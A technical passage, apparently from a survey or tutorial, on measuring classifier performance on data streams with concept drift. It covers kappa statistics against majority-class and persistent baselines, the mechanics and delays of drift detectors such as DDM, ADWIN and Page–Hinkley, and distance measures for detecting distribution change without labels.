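where P(i,i) is the probability that two consecutive examples both belong to class i, and M is the majority class. The left side is p_per itself, so the condition is little more than a restatement. A more useful version comes from noticing that both rules predict M after an example of M. They differ only after an example of some other class j, where the persistent classifier predicts j. It wins overall if the sum of P(j) × [P(j|j) − P(M|j)] over all the other classes is positive, where P(i|j) is the probability that an example of class i comes next after one of class j.

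Bifet and colleagues suggested in 2013 that, after a minority class, the last label is a better guess than the majority class M if the minority class repeats with a probability above 1/k, where k is the number of classes. This is wrong for three or more classes. With three classes, if class j is followed by itself 40% of the time and by M 50% of the time, M is the better guess after j, although 40% is more than a third.

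If the labels are independent, p_per is r_1² + … + r_k². By the same argument as for p_ran, this is never more than p_maj, and the two are equal when all classes are equally common. However, drift itself can create dependence. *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series* (2018) argues that any stream with concept drift also has temporal dependence. In the example where the share of A falls from 70% to 30%, each label is an independent draw, but p_per over the window is 0.58, while the most common class has a share of only 0.50. The persistent classifier does better here because the class shares changed. Real drift that left them unchanged would give it no advantage if the labels were otherwise independent.

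Temporal kappa uses the persistent classifier as its baseline:

κ_per = (p − p_per) / (1 − p_per)

The names are confusing. In 2013, Bifet and colleagues introduced this measure as "Kappa Plus" (κ+). Žliobaitė and colleagues, including the same researchers, later renamed it and used κ+ for a different measure that combines κ and κ_per. The website of MOA, a widely used data stream mining program, lists the 2013 measure as "Kappa+ or Kappa Temp". In CapyMOA, a newer Python library, *ClassificationEvaluator* reports it as `kappa_t`, next to `kappa` and `kappa_m`. Not all recent work uses the newer measures; *The Window Dilemma* (2026), for example, compares learning methods by their average κ over streams that include Elec2.

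### One classifier, three kappas

Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.848, or 152 errors per 1,000 examples, on a stream where the class shares are 0.58 and 0.42 and p_per is 0.853. These figures come from published results on Elec2. Suppose also that the classifier predicts the classes in the same proportions, so that p_ran = 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.513.

| Baseline | Baseline's errors per 1,000 | Kappa | Standard error in a window of 1,000 |
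|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled predictions | 487 | κ = 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Majority class | 420 | κ_m = 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Last label | 147 | κ_per = −0.03 | 0.08 |

The standard errors come from Cohen's formula, with each baseline's accuracy in place of p_ran, so they grow with the strength of the baseline.

An engineer who sees only κ would conclude that the model works well and leave it alone. κ_m would lead to the same decision, and it rules out the possibility that the model owes its accuracy to the larger class. κ_per shows that predicting the last label, which requires no features or training, does just as well. The κ_per of −0.03 is less than half a standard error from zero, so it does not show that the model is worse than this rule.

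A model that does worse than the persistent classifier may still have useful features. The two may make their mistakes on different examples, in which case combining them would beat both. Žliobaitė and colleagues do this by multiplying the model's probability for each class i by P(i | previous label) / P(i) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. In this stream, the smaller class makes up 42% of the labels and repeats 82.5% of the time. If the last label was the smaller class and the model gives that class a probability of 40%, its weight is 0.40 × 0.825/0.42 = 0.79. The larger class gets 0.60 × 0.175/0.58 = 0.18. After rescaling, the smaller class has a probability of 81%, so the prediction changes. The method assumes that the features depend only on the current label. If a feature already reflects the previous label, the correction counts that evidence twice.

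Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend a combined measure as the main score for stream classifiers:

κ+ = √( max(0, κ) × max(0, κ_per) )

κ+ is the geometric mean of κ and κ_per, with negative values set to 0. Without that step, two negative values would have a positive product and a very bad classifier would look good. The geometric mean was chosen because an arithmetic mean would let a high score on one measure make up for a low score on the other. For the classifier in the table, κ+ is 0. It would be 0 whether κ_per were −0.03 or −3, so it is of little use for following a model already below the baseline.

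κ+ can also be positive when a classifier is less accurate than always predicting the majority class, because neither κ nor κ_per uses that baseline. If the labels in the 70/30 example are independent, p_per is 0.58. The classifier with 65% accuracy then has a κ of 0.33, a κ_per of 0.17 and a κ+ of 0.23, although always predicting "positive" would be more accurate. The lower of κ_m and κ_per is a safer summary. It is positive only if the classifier beats both the majority class and the last label, and κ is then positive too, because κ_m (in its hindsight version) is never higher than κ.

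### Very unequal classes

κ_per is most misleading when one class is rare and its examples are scattered. A classifier that always predicts the majority class has an error rate of π, against 2π(1 − q) for the persistent classifier, so its κ_per is

1 − 1 / (2(1 − q))

If frauds are rare and arrive independently, a filter that never flags anything has a κ_per of about 0.50, while its κ and κ_m are both 0. On the ozone records, a forecaster that never predicts high ozone would have a κ_per of 0.44. The persistent classifier is a poor baseline here because it makes two mistakes for every isolated fraud, one on the fraud and one on the next transaction.

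When frauds are independent, the example filter has a κ_per of 0.65. Suppose fraudsters start working in bursts, so that the transaction after a fraud is also a fraud 60% of the time. If the filter's recall, its false flags and the overall number of frauds stay the same, κ_per falls to about 0.13. The filter is as good as before, but repeating the last label has become a much better strategy. A fall in κ_per can therefore come from a change in the order of the labels alone, just as a fall in κ can come from a change in their proportions.

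Unequal classes also affect the quick test for temporal dependence that Žliobaitė and colleagues suggest, which compares the two baselines on about 100 examples. The persistent classifier is more accurate than the majority-class baseline only if the minority class repeats more than half the time, so the test misses weaker dependence. They describe the ozone records as having no temporal dependence, but an ozone day is almost four times as likely after another ozone day as overall. A direct test would compare p_per with r_1² + … + r_k², its value for independent labels. For ozone the two differ by only about half a percentage point, and 100 days would contain about three ozone days, so this test would need a much longer sample.

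### Late labels and longer memories

κ_per assumes that the previous label is known when the next prediction is due. Žliobaitė and colleagues note that labels can arrive late, and leave open what a model that uses past labels should do then. For evaluation, a fair baseline would repeat the latest label that has actually arrived.

The difference can be large. Suppose that each label in the worked example depends only on the one before. The accuracy of repeating a label d steps old is then

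1 − 2π(1 − π)(1 − λ^d)

where λ is the probability that the minority class repeats plus the probability that the majority class repeats, minus 1. Here λ is about 0.70. With d = 1 the formula gives 0.853, as before. With d = 5 it gives 0.59, and the classifier's kappa against this baseline rises from −0.03 to 0.63. Whether the classifier is worth running depends in this case on how quickly the labels arrive. For card fraud, where most labels take weeks, the ordinary κ_per compares the filter with a rule that no bank could use.

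A model that keeps updating can also exploit recent labels even if they aren't among its input features, because it trains on them. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, studied this in neural networks that learn continuously from streams of photos. On a stream of landmark photos with 10,788 classes, repeating the last label was right 50% of the time, against 0.01% for random guessing. They built a network that retrains only its last layer, always on the most recent photos. It reached 82% accuracy on the next photos in the stream but only 5% on test photos drawn from the whole stream up to that point.

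With p_per at 50%, that network would have a κ_per of 0.64. κ_per detects a model that does no better than repeating the last label, but this network does better by telling apart the few landmarks it has just seen. The researchers changed the test examples instead of the baseline. They scored the model on photos that arrive a fixed number of steps later, using the smallest gap at which recent labels no longer help predict the new ones. Keeping the gap small also limits how much the stream can drift in between. By this measure, several leading methods scored much lower than before, and methods designed to retain old knowledge did best.

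## How drift detectors decide that a stream has changed

Most drift detectors take a stream of 0s and 1s as input. Each time a true label arrives, the monitoring software writes a 1 if the classifier was wrong and a 0 if it was right (some programs use the opposite coding). The detector raises an alarm when the share of 1s has risen by more than its rule allows, and the system then usually retrains or replaces the classifier. Because the detector needs only the errors, the same code works with any classifier. But an alarm does not identify the cause, because real drift, class-prior drift and a broken data feed can all produce the same rise in errors.

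The example used here for several detectors is a classifier whose error rate is 0.20 for a long time, until an abrupt drift raises it to 0.40. The calculations below replace random error counts with their averages, so the detection delays are typical values, and the delay in a single run could differ a good deal.

### DDM and its long memory

The Drift Detection Method (DDM) dates from 2004 and is still a standard point of comparison. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, start from the idea that a learner's error rate should fall, or at least not rise, as long as its examples come from one fixed distribution. A significant rise therefore suggests drift. The method works as follows:

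1. After each example, DDM computes p_i, the share of errors among the i examples since the last reset, and its standard deviation s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. If p_i + s_i is the lowest sum so far, DDM stores the two values as p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min, DDM issues a warning and starts to save examples.
4. If p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min, DDM raises an alarm. A new model, trained on the examples saved since the warning, replaces the old one, and the statistics start again.

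If the error rate drops back below the warning level before it reaches the alarm level, DDM treats the warning as false.

Suppose the error rate has been 0.20 for 1,000 examples. Then s_min is 0.0126, and the alarm level is 0.20 + 3 × 0.0126 = 0.238. After 150 examples at the new error rate, the running error rate is (200 + 60)/1,150 = 0.226 and its standard deviation is 0.012. They add up to 0.238, so the alarm comes after about 150 examples. A longer stable period delays it:

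| Stable examples before the drift | Warning after | Alarm after |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 70 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 205 | 420 |
| 100,000 | 640 | 1,280 |

The delay grows because p_i is an average over all examples since the last reset. With ten times as much history, the gap between the alarm level and 0.20 shrinks by a factor of √10, but each new error moves the average only a tenth as far, so the delay is roughly proportional to the square root of the length of the stable period. At 0.2 extra errors per example, the classifier makes about 30 extra errors before the alarm in the first row and about 84 in the second.

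DDM has the opposite problem when errors are rare. A classifier with a 5% error rate has about a 21% chance of classifying its first 30 examples correctly. DDM normally waits for 30 examples before testing, so after such a run p_min and s_min are both 0, and the next mistake triggers an alarm. The fraud filter from earlier sections makes 140 errors per 100,000 transactions. It would classify its first 30 transactions correctly 96% of the time, so DDM would almost always declare drift at the filter's first error. To use DDM on such a stream, one has to raise the minimum number of examples to several thousand.

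The Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM) addresses the first problem by periodically discarding the old examples of long concepts (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, 2022). By default, Johannes Haug's Python version, *module change_detection.tornado.rddm* (2022), cuts the history to the latest 7,000 examples when a concept reaches 40,000. It also turns a warning into an alarm if the warning lasts for 1,400 examples, and it replaces DDM's multipliers of 2 and 3 with 1.773 and 2.258. With these settings, the delay in the example is about 220 examples just after a cut and about 510 just before the next one. DDM would need about 820 after 40,000 stable examples, and its delay would keep growing. Part of RDDM's gain comes from its lower multipliers, which also make false alarms more likely.

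### Page–Hinkley: a running total of excess errors

The Page–Hinkley test, based on E. S. Page's 1954 work, adds up how far a classifier's errors exceed their usual level. After each example it adds x_t − x̄_t − τ to a running total, where x_t is 1 if the classifier was wrong and 0 if it was right, x̄_t is the average of these values so far, and τ is a small tolerance. It raises an alarm when the total exceeds its lowest value so far by more than a threshold λ.

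While the error rate is stable, the total falls slowly because of the tolerance. After the drift in the example, each example adds almost 0.2 on average. The documentation page *skmultiflow.drift_detection.PageHinkley* for scikit-multiflow, a Python tool for data streams, gives defaults of τ = 0.005 and λ = 50, so an alarm requires about 50 excess errors. If the total is at its minimum when the drift begins, the alarm comes after about 290 examples when the stable period lasted 1,000 examples, and after about 260 when it lasted 10,000. The test is slightly faster with a longer history because x̄_t takes longer to catch up with the new error rate.

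λ is a number of errors and takes no account of how noisy the stream is. If the total behaves like a random walk, a stable classifier with a 20% error rate sets off a false alarm roughly once in 60,000 examples at these settings. At a 10% error rate it is roughly once in 450,000, and at 50% once in 22,000. The software also applies a forgetting factor to the total, which makes false alarms rarer and barely affects the delay. An engineer who tunes λ on one classifier should still expect a different false-alarm rate on another.

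### ADWIN and SEED: every possible cut

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window W of recent values and looks for a place to cut it. For each cut it compares the average of the older part, with n_0 values, and of the newer part, with n_1 values. It drops the older part if the averages differ by more than

ε_cut = √( ln(4|W|/δ) / (2m) ), where 1/m = 1/n_0 + 1/n_1

Here |W| is the number of values in the window and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its expected value. The factor |W| inside the logarithm compensates for testing many cuts at once.

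In the example, with the common default δ = 0.002, m is 210 after 10,000 stable examples and 215 at the higher error rate. This makes ε_cut 0.20, which is the size of the change. With only 1,000 stable examples, ε_cut reaches 0.20 after 225 examples at the higher error rate. The length of the history hardly affects the delay because ADWIN can cut the window where the change happened, which keeps the old examples out of the newer average. ADWIN also reacts when errors become rarer, which matters for a model that is still learning. Most software uses a less conservative threshold based on the variance of the window, which shortens the delay but relies on a normal approximation.

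SEED makes the same comparison at fewer places. It stores the stream in blocks, considers cuts only at the boundaries between them, and merges neighbouring blocks whose averages are similar. Bayram and colleagues describe its threshold as Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of comparisons. SEED therefore needs less computation per example, but it can locate a change only to the nearest block.

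### STEPD and ABCD

STEPD, the Statistical Test of Equal Proportions, compares the accuracy on the latest examples with the accuracy on all the earlier ones since the last reset. Write a_o for the accuracy on the n_o older examples, a_r for the accuracy on the n_r recent ones, p̂ for the accuracy over both groups together, and h for 1/n_o + 1/n_r. The test statistic is then

T = ( |a_o − a_r| − h/2 ) / √( h p̂(1 − p̂) )

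The second term in the numerator corrects for error counts being whole numbers. If accuracy has not changed, T approximately follows the standard normal distribution. The 2020 review *Learning under Concept Drift* gives the suggested significance levels as 0.05 for a warning and 0.003 for drift, which correspond to T = 1.96 and T = 2.97 in a two-sided test.

STEPD's recent group usually contains 30 examples. With 1,000 older examples and an error rate of 0.20, 11 errors among the latest 30 produce a warning and 14 produce an alarm. After the error rate rises to 0.40, a group of 30 contains 12 errors on average, two short of the alarm threshold, but STEPD repeats the test with every new example and will usually raise its alarm within about 100. Repeating the test also causes false alarms. On a stable stream with an error rate of 0.20, the probability that a given group of 30 has 14 or more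 errors is only 0.0009, but a new group forms with every example, so a false alarm should occur every several thousand examples.

ABCD, the Adaptive Bernstein Change Detector, uses the features and no labels. It learns to compress each example into fewer numbers and reconstruct the original from them, then monitors the reconstruction error. If the features change, the old compression fits them less well. Like ADWIN, it looks for a cut in an adaptive window, but its threshold comes from Bernstein's inequality, which uses both the variance and the range of the values. Cerqueira and colleagues list it among the detectors for streams whose labels arrive late, and found that SEED, STEPD and ABCD consistently outperformed the other detectors in their benchmark. The main difficulty with all label-free detectors is that the features can change without affecting the classifier's accuracy.

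### What the guarantees cover

ADWIN has the clearest guarantees of these methods. If the expected error rate is constant throughout the window, the probability that ADWIN cuts the window at any one step is at most δ. With δ = 0.002, this limit allows up to 200 false alarms on average in 100,000 examples, although the real number is far lower because Hoeffding's inequality is very conservative.

*Learning under Concept Drift* also reports that δ limits the rate of missed changes, but this holds only when the two true averages differ by more than 2ε_cut. In the example, the chance of an alarm is about one half when ε_cut falls to 0.20, after about 215 examples. The limit on missed changes applies only once ε_cut falls to 0.10, after about 920 examples.

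The other detectors have weaker guarantees. Gama and colleagues describe DDM's two levels as 95% and 99% confidence levels, but these apply to a single test of a single average. DDM tests after every example, and it compares the current error rate with the lowest one so far, which is low partly by chance. ECDD raises an alarm when an average weighted towards recent errors rises too far above the long-run error rate. Its designers set the limit by experiment so that false alarms come a chosen number of examples apart on average, which is probably the most useful kind of assurance for someone who has to respond to the alarms.

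All of these calculations assume that, without drift, the 0s and 1s are independent and have a constant expected value. A model that keeps learning violates the second assumption because its error rate falls even though the concept is the same.

The first assumption is harder to check. Žliobaitė and colleagues analyse it for a fixed classifier and two classes, A and B. They prove that the errors are independent if the examples are independent, if the classifier has the same error rate on both classes, or if P(error|A)/P(error|B) equals [P(B|B) − P(B)] / [P(A|A) − P(A)], where P(A|A) is the probability that an A follows an A.

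The third condition is misprinted. In the proof, each error rate is multiplied by the share of its class, and the proposition leaves these shares out. Putting them back makes the condition redundant in a stable stream. Write a and b for the two error rates, π_A and π_B for the class shares, and λ for P(A|A) + P(B|B) − 1, which measures how strongly labels persist. Then P(A|A) − π_A = λπ_B and P(B|B) − π_B = λπ_A, and the covariance between one error and the next simplifies to

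λ π_A π_B (a − b)²

If both classes occur, this is zero only when the labels are independent (λ = 0) or the two error rates are equal, so the third condition adds nothing to the first two.

The formula also shows how much the dependence matters. In the earlier example based on the Elec2 electricity stream, the class shares are 0.58 and 0.42 and λ = 0.70. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of the larger class and 22% of the smaller one then has an overall error rate of 15%. The covariances at all lags together increase the variance of its average error rate by about 13%, which has little effect on a detector. For Bifet and Frank's matrix, with error rates of 10% and 41%, the same λ would increase the variance by about 50%.

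Žliobaitė and colleagues remark, without giving figures, that the violation has little practical effect, especially if the test uses 50 or more observations. Their remark fits the first of these calculations, but not the ninefold variance that Prati and de Faria measured on Elec2, even if part of that came from real drift. The proof assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the current true label. On a recorded stream, neighbouring examples also have similar features, so a classifier that gets one half-hour of the electricity market wrong will often get the next one wrong for the same reason. A larger sample doesn't remove this effect, because dependence multiplies the variance of an average by about the same factor whether the average covers 500 examples or 50,000.

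If the true variance of the running error rate is nine times DDM's estimate, the true standard deviation is three times s_i. Just after a long stable period, a rise of about 2s_min in the running error rate sets off an alarm. That is only two thirds of a true standard deviation, so false alarms become routine. An engineer could estimate the ratio of the true standard deviation to s_i on data believed to be stable, and multiply s_i by it. In the example with 10,000 stable examples, multiplying by 3 would increase the detection delay from 420 examples to about 1,400.

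### Detectors for unequal classes

When one class is rare, the overall error rate is a poor signal even if all the assumptions hold. After the leak that triples the number of frauds, the fraud filter makes 220 errors per 100,000 transactions instead of 140. It would also make 220 if the number of frauds had not changed but the filter's recall had fallen from 80% to 40%. A detector that follows the error rate cannot distinguish these cases, although the second calls for a new model and the first may not.

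Wang, Minku and colleagues, in *Concept Drift Detection for Online Class Imbalance Learning*, simulated streams of 1,000 examples in which one class initially made up 10%. In one version, that class's share jumped to 90% halfway through while the concept stayed the same. In another, the rule that defined the classes changed but their shares did not. Overall accuracy fell further in the first version, even though the concept had not changed. With decision trees and naive Bayes, recall on the initial minority class fell clearly and consistently only when the concept changed. Neural networks often had such poor recall from the start that it could not fall much further.

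DDM-OCI (DDM for online class imbalance) applies DDM's rule to minority-class recall. Whenever an example of the minority class arrives, it updates the recall R to 0.9R + 0.1 if the classifier was right and to 0.9R if it was wrong. It raises an alarm when R − s ≤ R_max − 3s_max, where R_max and s_max are the values of R and s when R + s was highest. In most of its developers' tests, DDM-OCI responded to the new concept earlier than DDM but raised more false alarms.

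Wang and Abraham (2015), in *Concept Drift Detection for Streaming Data*, trace the false alarms to DDM-OCI's formula for s, √(R(1 − R)/i), which treats R as a plain average of i examples. But R gives most of its weight to the last twenty or so minority examples, however long the stream is. For a true recall of 0.80, the standard deviation of R stays at about 0.09, while s falls to 0.013 by i = 1,000. The alarm level is then only about 0.04 below the best value R has reached, and R will drop that far by chance.

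Their own detector, Linear Four Rates, follows recall, specificity, precision and the negative predictive value (the share of negative predictions that are correct). Each new example affects two of the four. A fraud that the filter catches, for example, raises recall and precision. For each rate the detector keeps a weighted average like R, and it gets its limits by simulation:

1. It estimates the rate's long-run value from all the examples since the last reset.
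2. It generates many random sequences of 0s and 1s with that probability and computes the weighted average of each.
3. It takes the extreme quantiles of the results as limits, for example the lowest and highest 0.01%.

Since the limits depend on only a few numbers, the software can compute a table of them in advance, so each new example takes a constant amount of work. If the user accepts a risk of ε at each step, a stable stream should produce a false alarm about once every 1/ε steps for each rate. This holds only if the outcomes are independent.

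Wang and Abraham illustrate the advantage with 100 examples, of which 20 are positive:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 15 | 5 |
| Positives missed | 5 | 15 |
| Negatives marked positive | 15 | 5 |
| Negatives passed | 65 | 75 |
| Errors | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| κ | 0.47 | 0.23 |

The error rate does not change, so DDM detects nothing, although the classifier now misses three quarters of the positives. Linear Four Rates would detect the fall in recall. It would also react to pure class-prior drift, since precision changes with the class mix, but the engineer can see which rate crossed its limit. In the leak example, precision rises and recall stays at 80%, which is no reason to replace the filter.

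### Why windowed kappa cannot simply replace the errors

In this example κ falls by half while the error rate stays the same, but the thresholds of DDM and ADWIN are not valid if the detectors receive windowed κ in place of the errors. κ is computed over a whole window, unlike an error, which is a 0 or 1 for one example. If the software computes κ after every example, two successive values from a window of 1,000 share 999 examples. A thousand consecutive values of κ therefore contain about as much independent information as one or two separate windows, but the detector's formula counts them as a thousand observations.

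ADWIN shows how large the effect is. For windows of tens of thousands of values and δ = 0.002, ε_cut is about 3/√m. If the stream consists of independent errors with an error rate of 15%, the difference between the averages on either side of a cut has a standard deviation of 0.36/√m, which puts the threshold more than eight standard deviations away. If ADWIN monitors windowed κ instead, the difference is much noisier, because κ averaged over a stretch much longer than its window is about as noisy as a single κ computed from the whole stretch. By the standard errors given earlier, the standard deviation of the difference is about 1.24/√m for Bifet and Frank's matrix and 8.1/√m for the fraud filter. For the matrix, the threshold is about 2.4 standard deviations away, and since ADWIN tests many cuts, false alarms will be common. For the fraud filter, it is less than half a standard deviation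 away, so ADWIN would raise alarms almost continually on a stable stream.

ADWIN's form of Hoeffding's inequality also requires values between 0 and 1, but κ can be negative. Rescaling κ from the range −1 to 1 doubles the threshold, which is still too low for the fraud filter. κ_m and κ_per have no lower limit, so the inequality gives no threshold for them. DDM's formula for s_i is valid only for the mean of 0s and 1s, and for a negative κ it requires the square root of a negative number. Page–Hinkley has no such formula, but its λ is a count of excess errors and would need a new value for each window size and class mix. Overlapping windows are probably one reason for the high false-alarm rates that Brzezinski and colleagues found when they passed windowed measures to the Page–Hinkley test.

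If the examples are independent, computing κ once per non-overlapping window makes its values independent too. But with windows of 1,000 examples, a detector that needs 30 values before its first test must wait for 30,000 examples. Some methods use κ to compare two classifiers on the same window, and the section on adaptation experiments covers them.

With two classes, it is simpler to give a detector a separate stream of 0s and 1s for each class. Each value then belongs to a single example, ADWIN's threshold is valid to the extent that the examples are independent, and class-prior drift alone changes neither error rate. However, detecting a change in the rare class takes longer. If the fraud filter's recall fell from 80% to 40% after a history of 1,000 frauds, ADWIN would need about 48 more frauds, or 24,000 transactions, to detect the drop. At 180,000 transactions a day, roughly the volume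 in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, that takes about three hours, so most of the delay would come from waiting for the labels, which can take weeks to arrive.

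## Measuring distribution change directly, and what unlabelled data can show

Detectors that monitor a classifier's errors cannot work until labels arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts this delay at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where lenders learn the outcome only when the loan matures. In the meantime, a bank sees every transaction, so it could compare this month's data directly with last month's. This requires a measure of the distance between two distributions that does not depend on any classifier.

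### The size of a drift

Suppose a bank's system passes only suspicious transactions to a frozen classifier, which labels every large one fraudulent and every small one legitimate. The table gives the share of each combination in each of two months.

| Amount and true label | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Small, legitimate | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Small, fraudulent | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Large, legitimate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
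| Large, fraudulent | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

Here it is ½ × (0.12 + 0.12) = 0.12, which means that 12% of the probability has moved from one row to another. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The Hellinger distance has the same range but compares square roots:

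H(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ (√P(z) − √Q(z))² )

The Hellinger distance for the table is 0.15. Its square roots give more weight to changes in rare events. When the leak described in earlier sections raises the share of frauds from 0.2% to 0.6%, the total variation distance is only 0.004, but the Hellinger distance is 0.023.

In *Characterizing Concept Drift*, Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015) define several measures based on such a distance. The magnitude of a drift is the distance between the distributions at its start and end, and its duration is the time between them. Its path length is the sum of the distances over many short steps. If the share of small frauds rises from 0.05 to 0.17 over six weeks and returns to 0.05 over the next six, the duration is twelve weeks, the magnitude is 0 and the path length is 0.24. A bank that compares only the first week with the last would miss this drift.

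These distances are easy to estimate from data with four rows, but almost impossible with many features, as the electricity stream shows. Webb, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Concept Drift*, divided each of the stream's five numeric features into five ranges and compared the 30 days before each date with the 30 days after. With a two-valued label, this gives 6,250 combinations, but 30 days of half-hourly records contain only 1,440 examples. If the examples were spread evenly over the combinations, two such samples from the same distribution would have an estimated distance of about 0.81, although the true distance is 0. Real records are much less evenly spread, which reduces the error, but each new feature multiplies the number of combinations.

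The true distance also grows with the number of features. Webb and colleagues prove that adding a feature can never reduce either distance, so in data with many features both are likely to be close to 1. For example, if each of 100 independent features drifts by a small Hellinger distance of 0.14, their joint distance is 0.93. A value that high gives little information about which features changed or whether the change matters.

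To solve this, they measured the drift of single features and small groups of features. On the electricity stream, they found a sudden change on 2 May 1997, when trading between Australian states began. Until then, Victoria's price and demand and the power transferred between states had been constant in the data. The class proportions drifted little throughout the stream.

The result also depends on which periods are compared. In the airline records, the distribution of flights changed considerably from Friday to Saturday and from Saturday to Sunday, but differed little between the first week and the second. *The Window Dilemma* gives the example of a variable whose mean rises steadily from 0 to 10. If a detector splits the record in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5, half of the real change. The paper concludes more broadly that a detected drift is partly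 a product of the chosen windows, and in practice there is usually no record of the true drifts to check it against.

### What a distance says about accuracy

The total variation distance has a second definition that links it to accuracy. It is the largest difference |P(E) − Q(E)| over all sets E of possible examples. Let C be the set of all pairs of input and label that a frozen classifier gets right. Its accuracy is P(C) in one period and Q(C) in the other, and C is one of the sets E. Therefore

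|P(C) − Q(C)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

A frozen model's accuracy cannot change by more than the total variation distance between the two periods. In the table, the classifier's accuracy falls from 0.55 + 0.35 = 0.90 to 0.43 + 0.35 = 0.78. That fall alone proves a distance of at least 0.12, which here is the exact distance. (The 2020 review *Learning under Concept Drift* defines total variation as twice this quantity, so its figure would be 0.24.)

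The bound applies to true accuracies. If 0.90 and 0.78 are estimates from two windows of 1,000 independent examples each, we can be 95% confident that the distance is at least 0.09. Bounding the distance this way is still far easier than estimating thousands of combinations, because it only requires knowing whether the classifier was right or wrong on each example.

A large distance, however, does not imply a change in accuracy. Suppose the share of small legitimate transactions falls from 0.55 to 0.25 and that of large frauds rises from 0.35 to 0.65. The distance is 0.30, but the accuracy is still 0.90 because the classifier gets both kinds right. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) illustrates this with two classifiers trained on different features of the same data, where the same shift leaves one unaffected and makes the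 other useless.

A small distance can also be serious when one class is rare. If fraudsters changed all their methods overnight and the fraud filter's recall fell from 80% to zero, the total variation distance would be at most 0.002, because frauds are only 0.2% of the stream. A bank would do better to measure the distance among frauds alone, which could be as high as 1, but it needs labels to do that.

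The bound does not hold for an updating model, because the set C changes as the model learns. The model's accuracy can therefore stay at 0.90 through a complete change of concept. To use the bound, an engineer can run a frozen copy of the model alongside the updating one.

A 2015 experiment by Webb and colleagues shows that larger drift can eventually leave an updating model more accurate. They generated streams with five features of three values each and a fixed label for each of the 243 combinations. After 100,000 examples they changed only p(X). The larger this change, the more the error of a Hoeffding tree jumped at first, but the lower it was in the end. A million examples later, the tree had a lower error than on the matching stream without drift in 126 cases and a higher one in 75, and they tied in the rest. The tree probably learned combinations that had been too rare to learn until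 the drift made them common. The streams were artificial and the labels had no noise, so it is unclear how often this happens elsewhere.

### Why κ has no equally simple bound

In the table, κ falls by 0.23, from 0.79 to 0.56, for a distance of 0.12. The fall in κ can be much larger relative to the distance. If frauds disappear from the fraud filter's stream, the distance is 0.002, but κ falls from 0.69 to 0, as in the one-class windows described earlier.

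Accuracy is the probability of one fixed set of examples, whereas κ is one minus the error rate divided by 1 − p_ran, and the drift can change both parts of that fraction. If TV is the distance, the error rate changes by at most TV and p_ran by at most 2 TV. It follows that

|change in κ| ≤ TV × (3 − 2κ) / (1 − p_ran′)

where κ is the value before the drift and p_ran′ the chance accuracy after it. For the table this gives a limit of 0.34. When one class is very rare, 1 − p_ran′ is close to zero and the limit is too high to be useful. A fall in κ therefore gives no minimum size for a drift unless one also knows the class proportions and the predictions.

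The same denominator magnifies differences between classifiers. On the ozone records in *The Window Dilemma*, always predicting the majority class gave an accuracy of 92.3% and a κ of 0, while a Hoeffding tree restarted at regular intervals gave 92.8% and a κ of 0.19.

### The limit of unlabelled data

In the table, 60% of transactions are small and 40% are large in both months, so March and June look the same without labels. But the share of small transactions that are fraudulent rose from 8% to 28%, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 12 points.

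A label-free detector cannot distinguish a change in p(y|X) from no drift if p(X) stays the same. It computes its alarm from the inputs, and perhaps from the predictions and confidence scores of a frozen model, which are themselves computed from the inputs. All these quantities keep the same distribution, so the probability of an alarm is the same as without drift. A better algorithm or a longer stream does not help. The exception is a model that continues to train on new labels, since its predictions then carry some information about those labels.

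Solozobov checked this on 1.37 million loans from 11 years of the online lender Lending Club. The monitor tracked the distribution of the features, the distribution of the model's scores, the uncertainty of its predictions and its confidence. When Solozobov changed only the relation between features and labels, none of the four measures changed at all in any window. This was certain in advance because the calculation does not use the labels, so the result is more a test of the software than evidence about loans. Less predictably, ordinary drift over the 11 years pushed the combined alarm score to its maximum in the later windows, even without any artificial change, because the monitor always compared new loans with the same old reference period.

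Labels don't help if a test looks at each column separately. Suppose that in June the share of small frauds rises by 0.12, as before, and the share of large frauds falls by 0.12, while the distribution of amounts stays the same. Frauds are still 40% of the stream and small transactions 60%, but accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.66. Only a test on amount and label together can detect this change. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) compares both kinds of test on artificial streams built to keep p(X) constant.

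A test that uses labels can also miss drift. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) studies a method that scores how unusual each new label is given its input and raises an alarm if the scores change. Suppose X and y are both numbers with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the mean of X rises by 1 and the mean of y by 0.8, the relation between them does not change, and neither do the scores. Yet the total variation distance between the old and new joint distributions is 0.38. For a model that predicts y from X equally well everywhere, this drift is harmless and an alarm would be unnecessary.

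### Detectors that need no labels

The simplest label-free detectors test each feature separately. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares a recent window with a reference window and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions, which give the share of values below each threshold. With 30 independent features and a 5% risk of error for each, at least one false alarm occurs in 79% of comparisons. Dividing the risk by the number of features solves this, but large windows still make tiny changes significant. At a significance level of 0.001, the test detects a gap of 0.087 with windows of 1,000 examples and a gap of 0.009 with windows of 100,000. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice.

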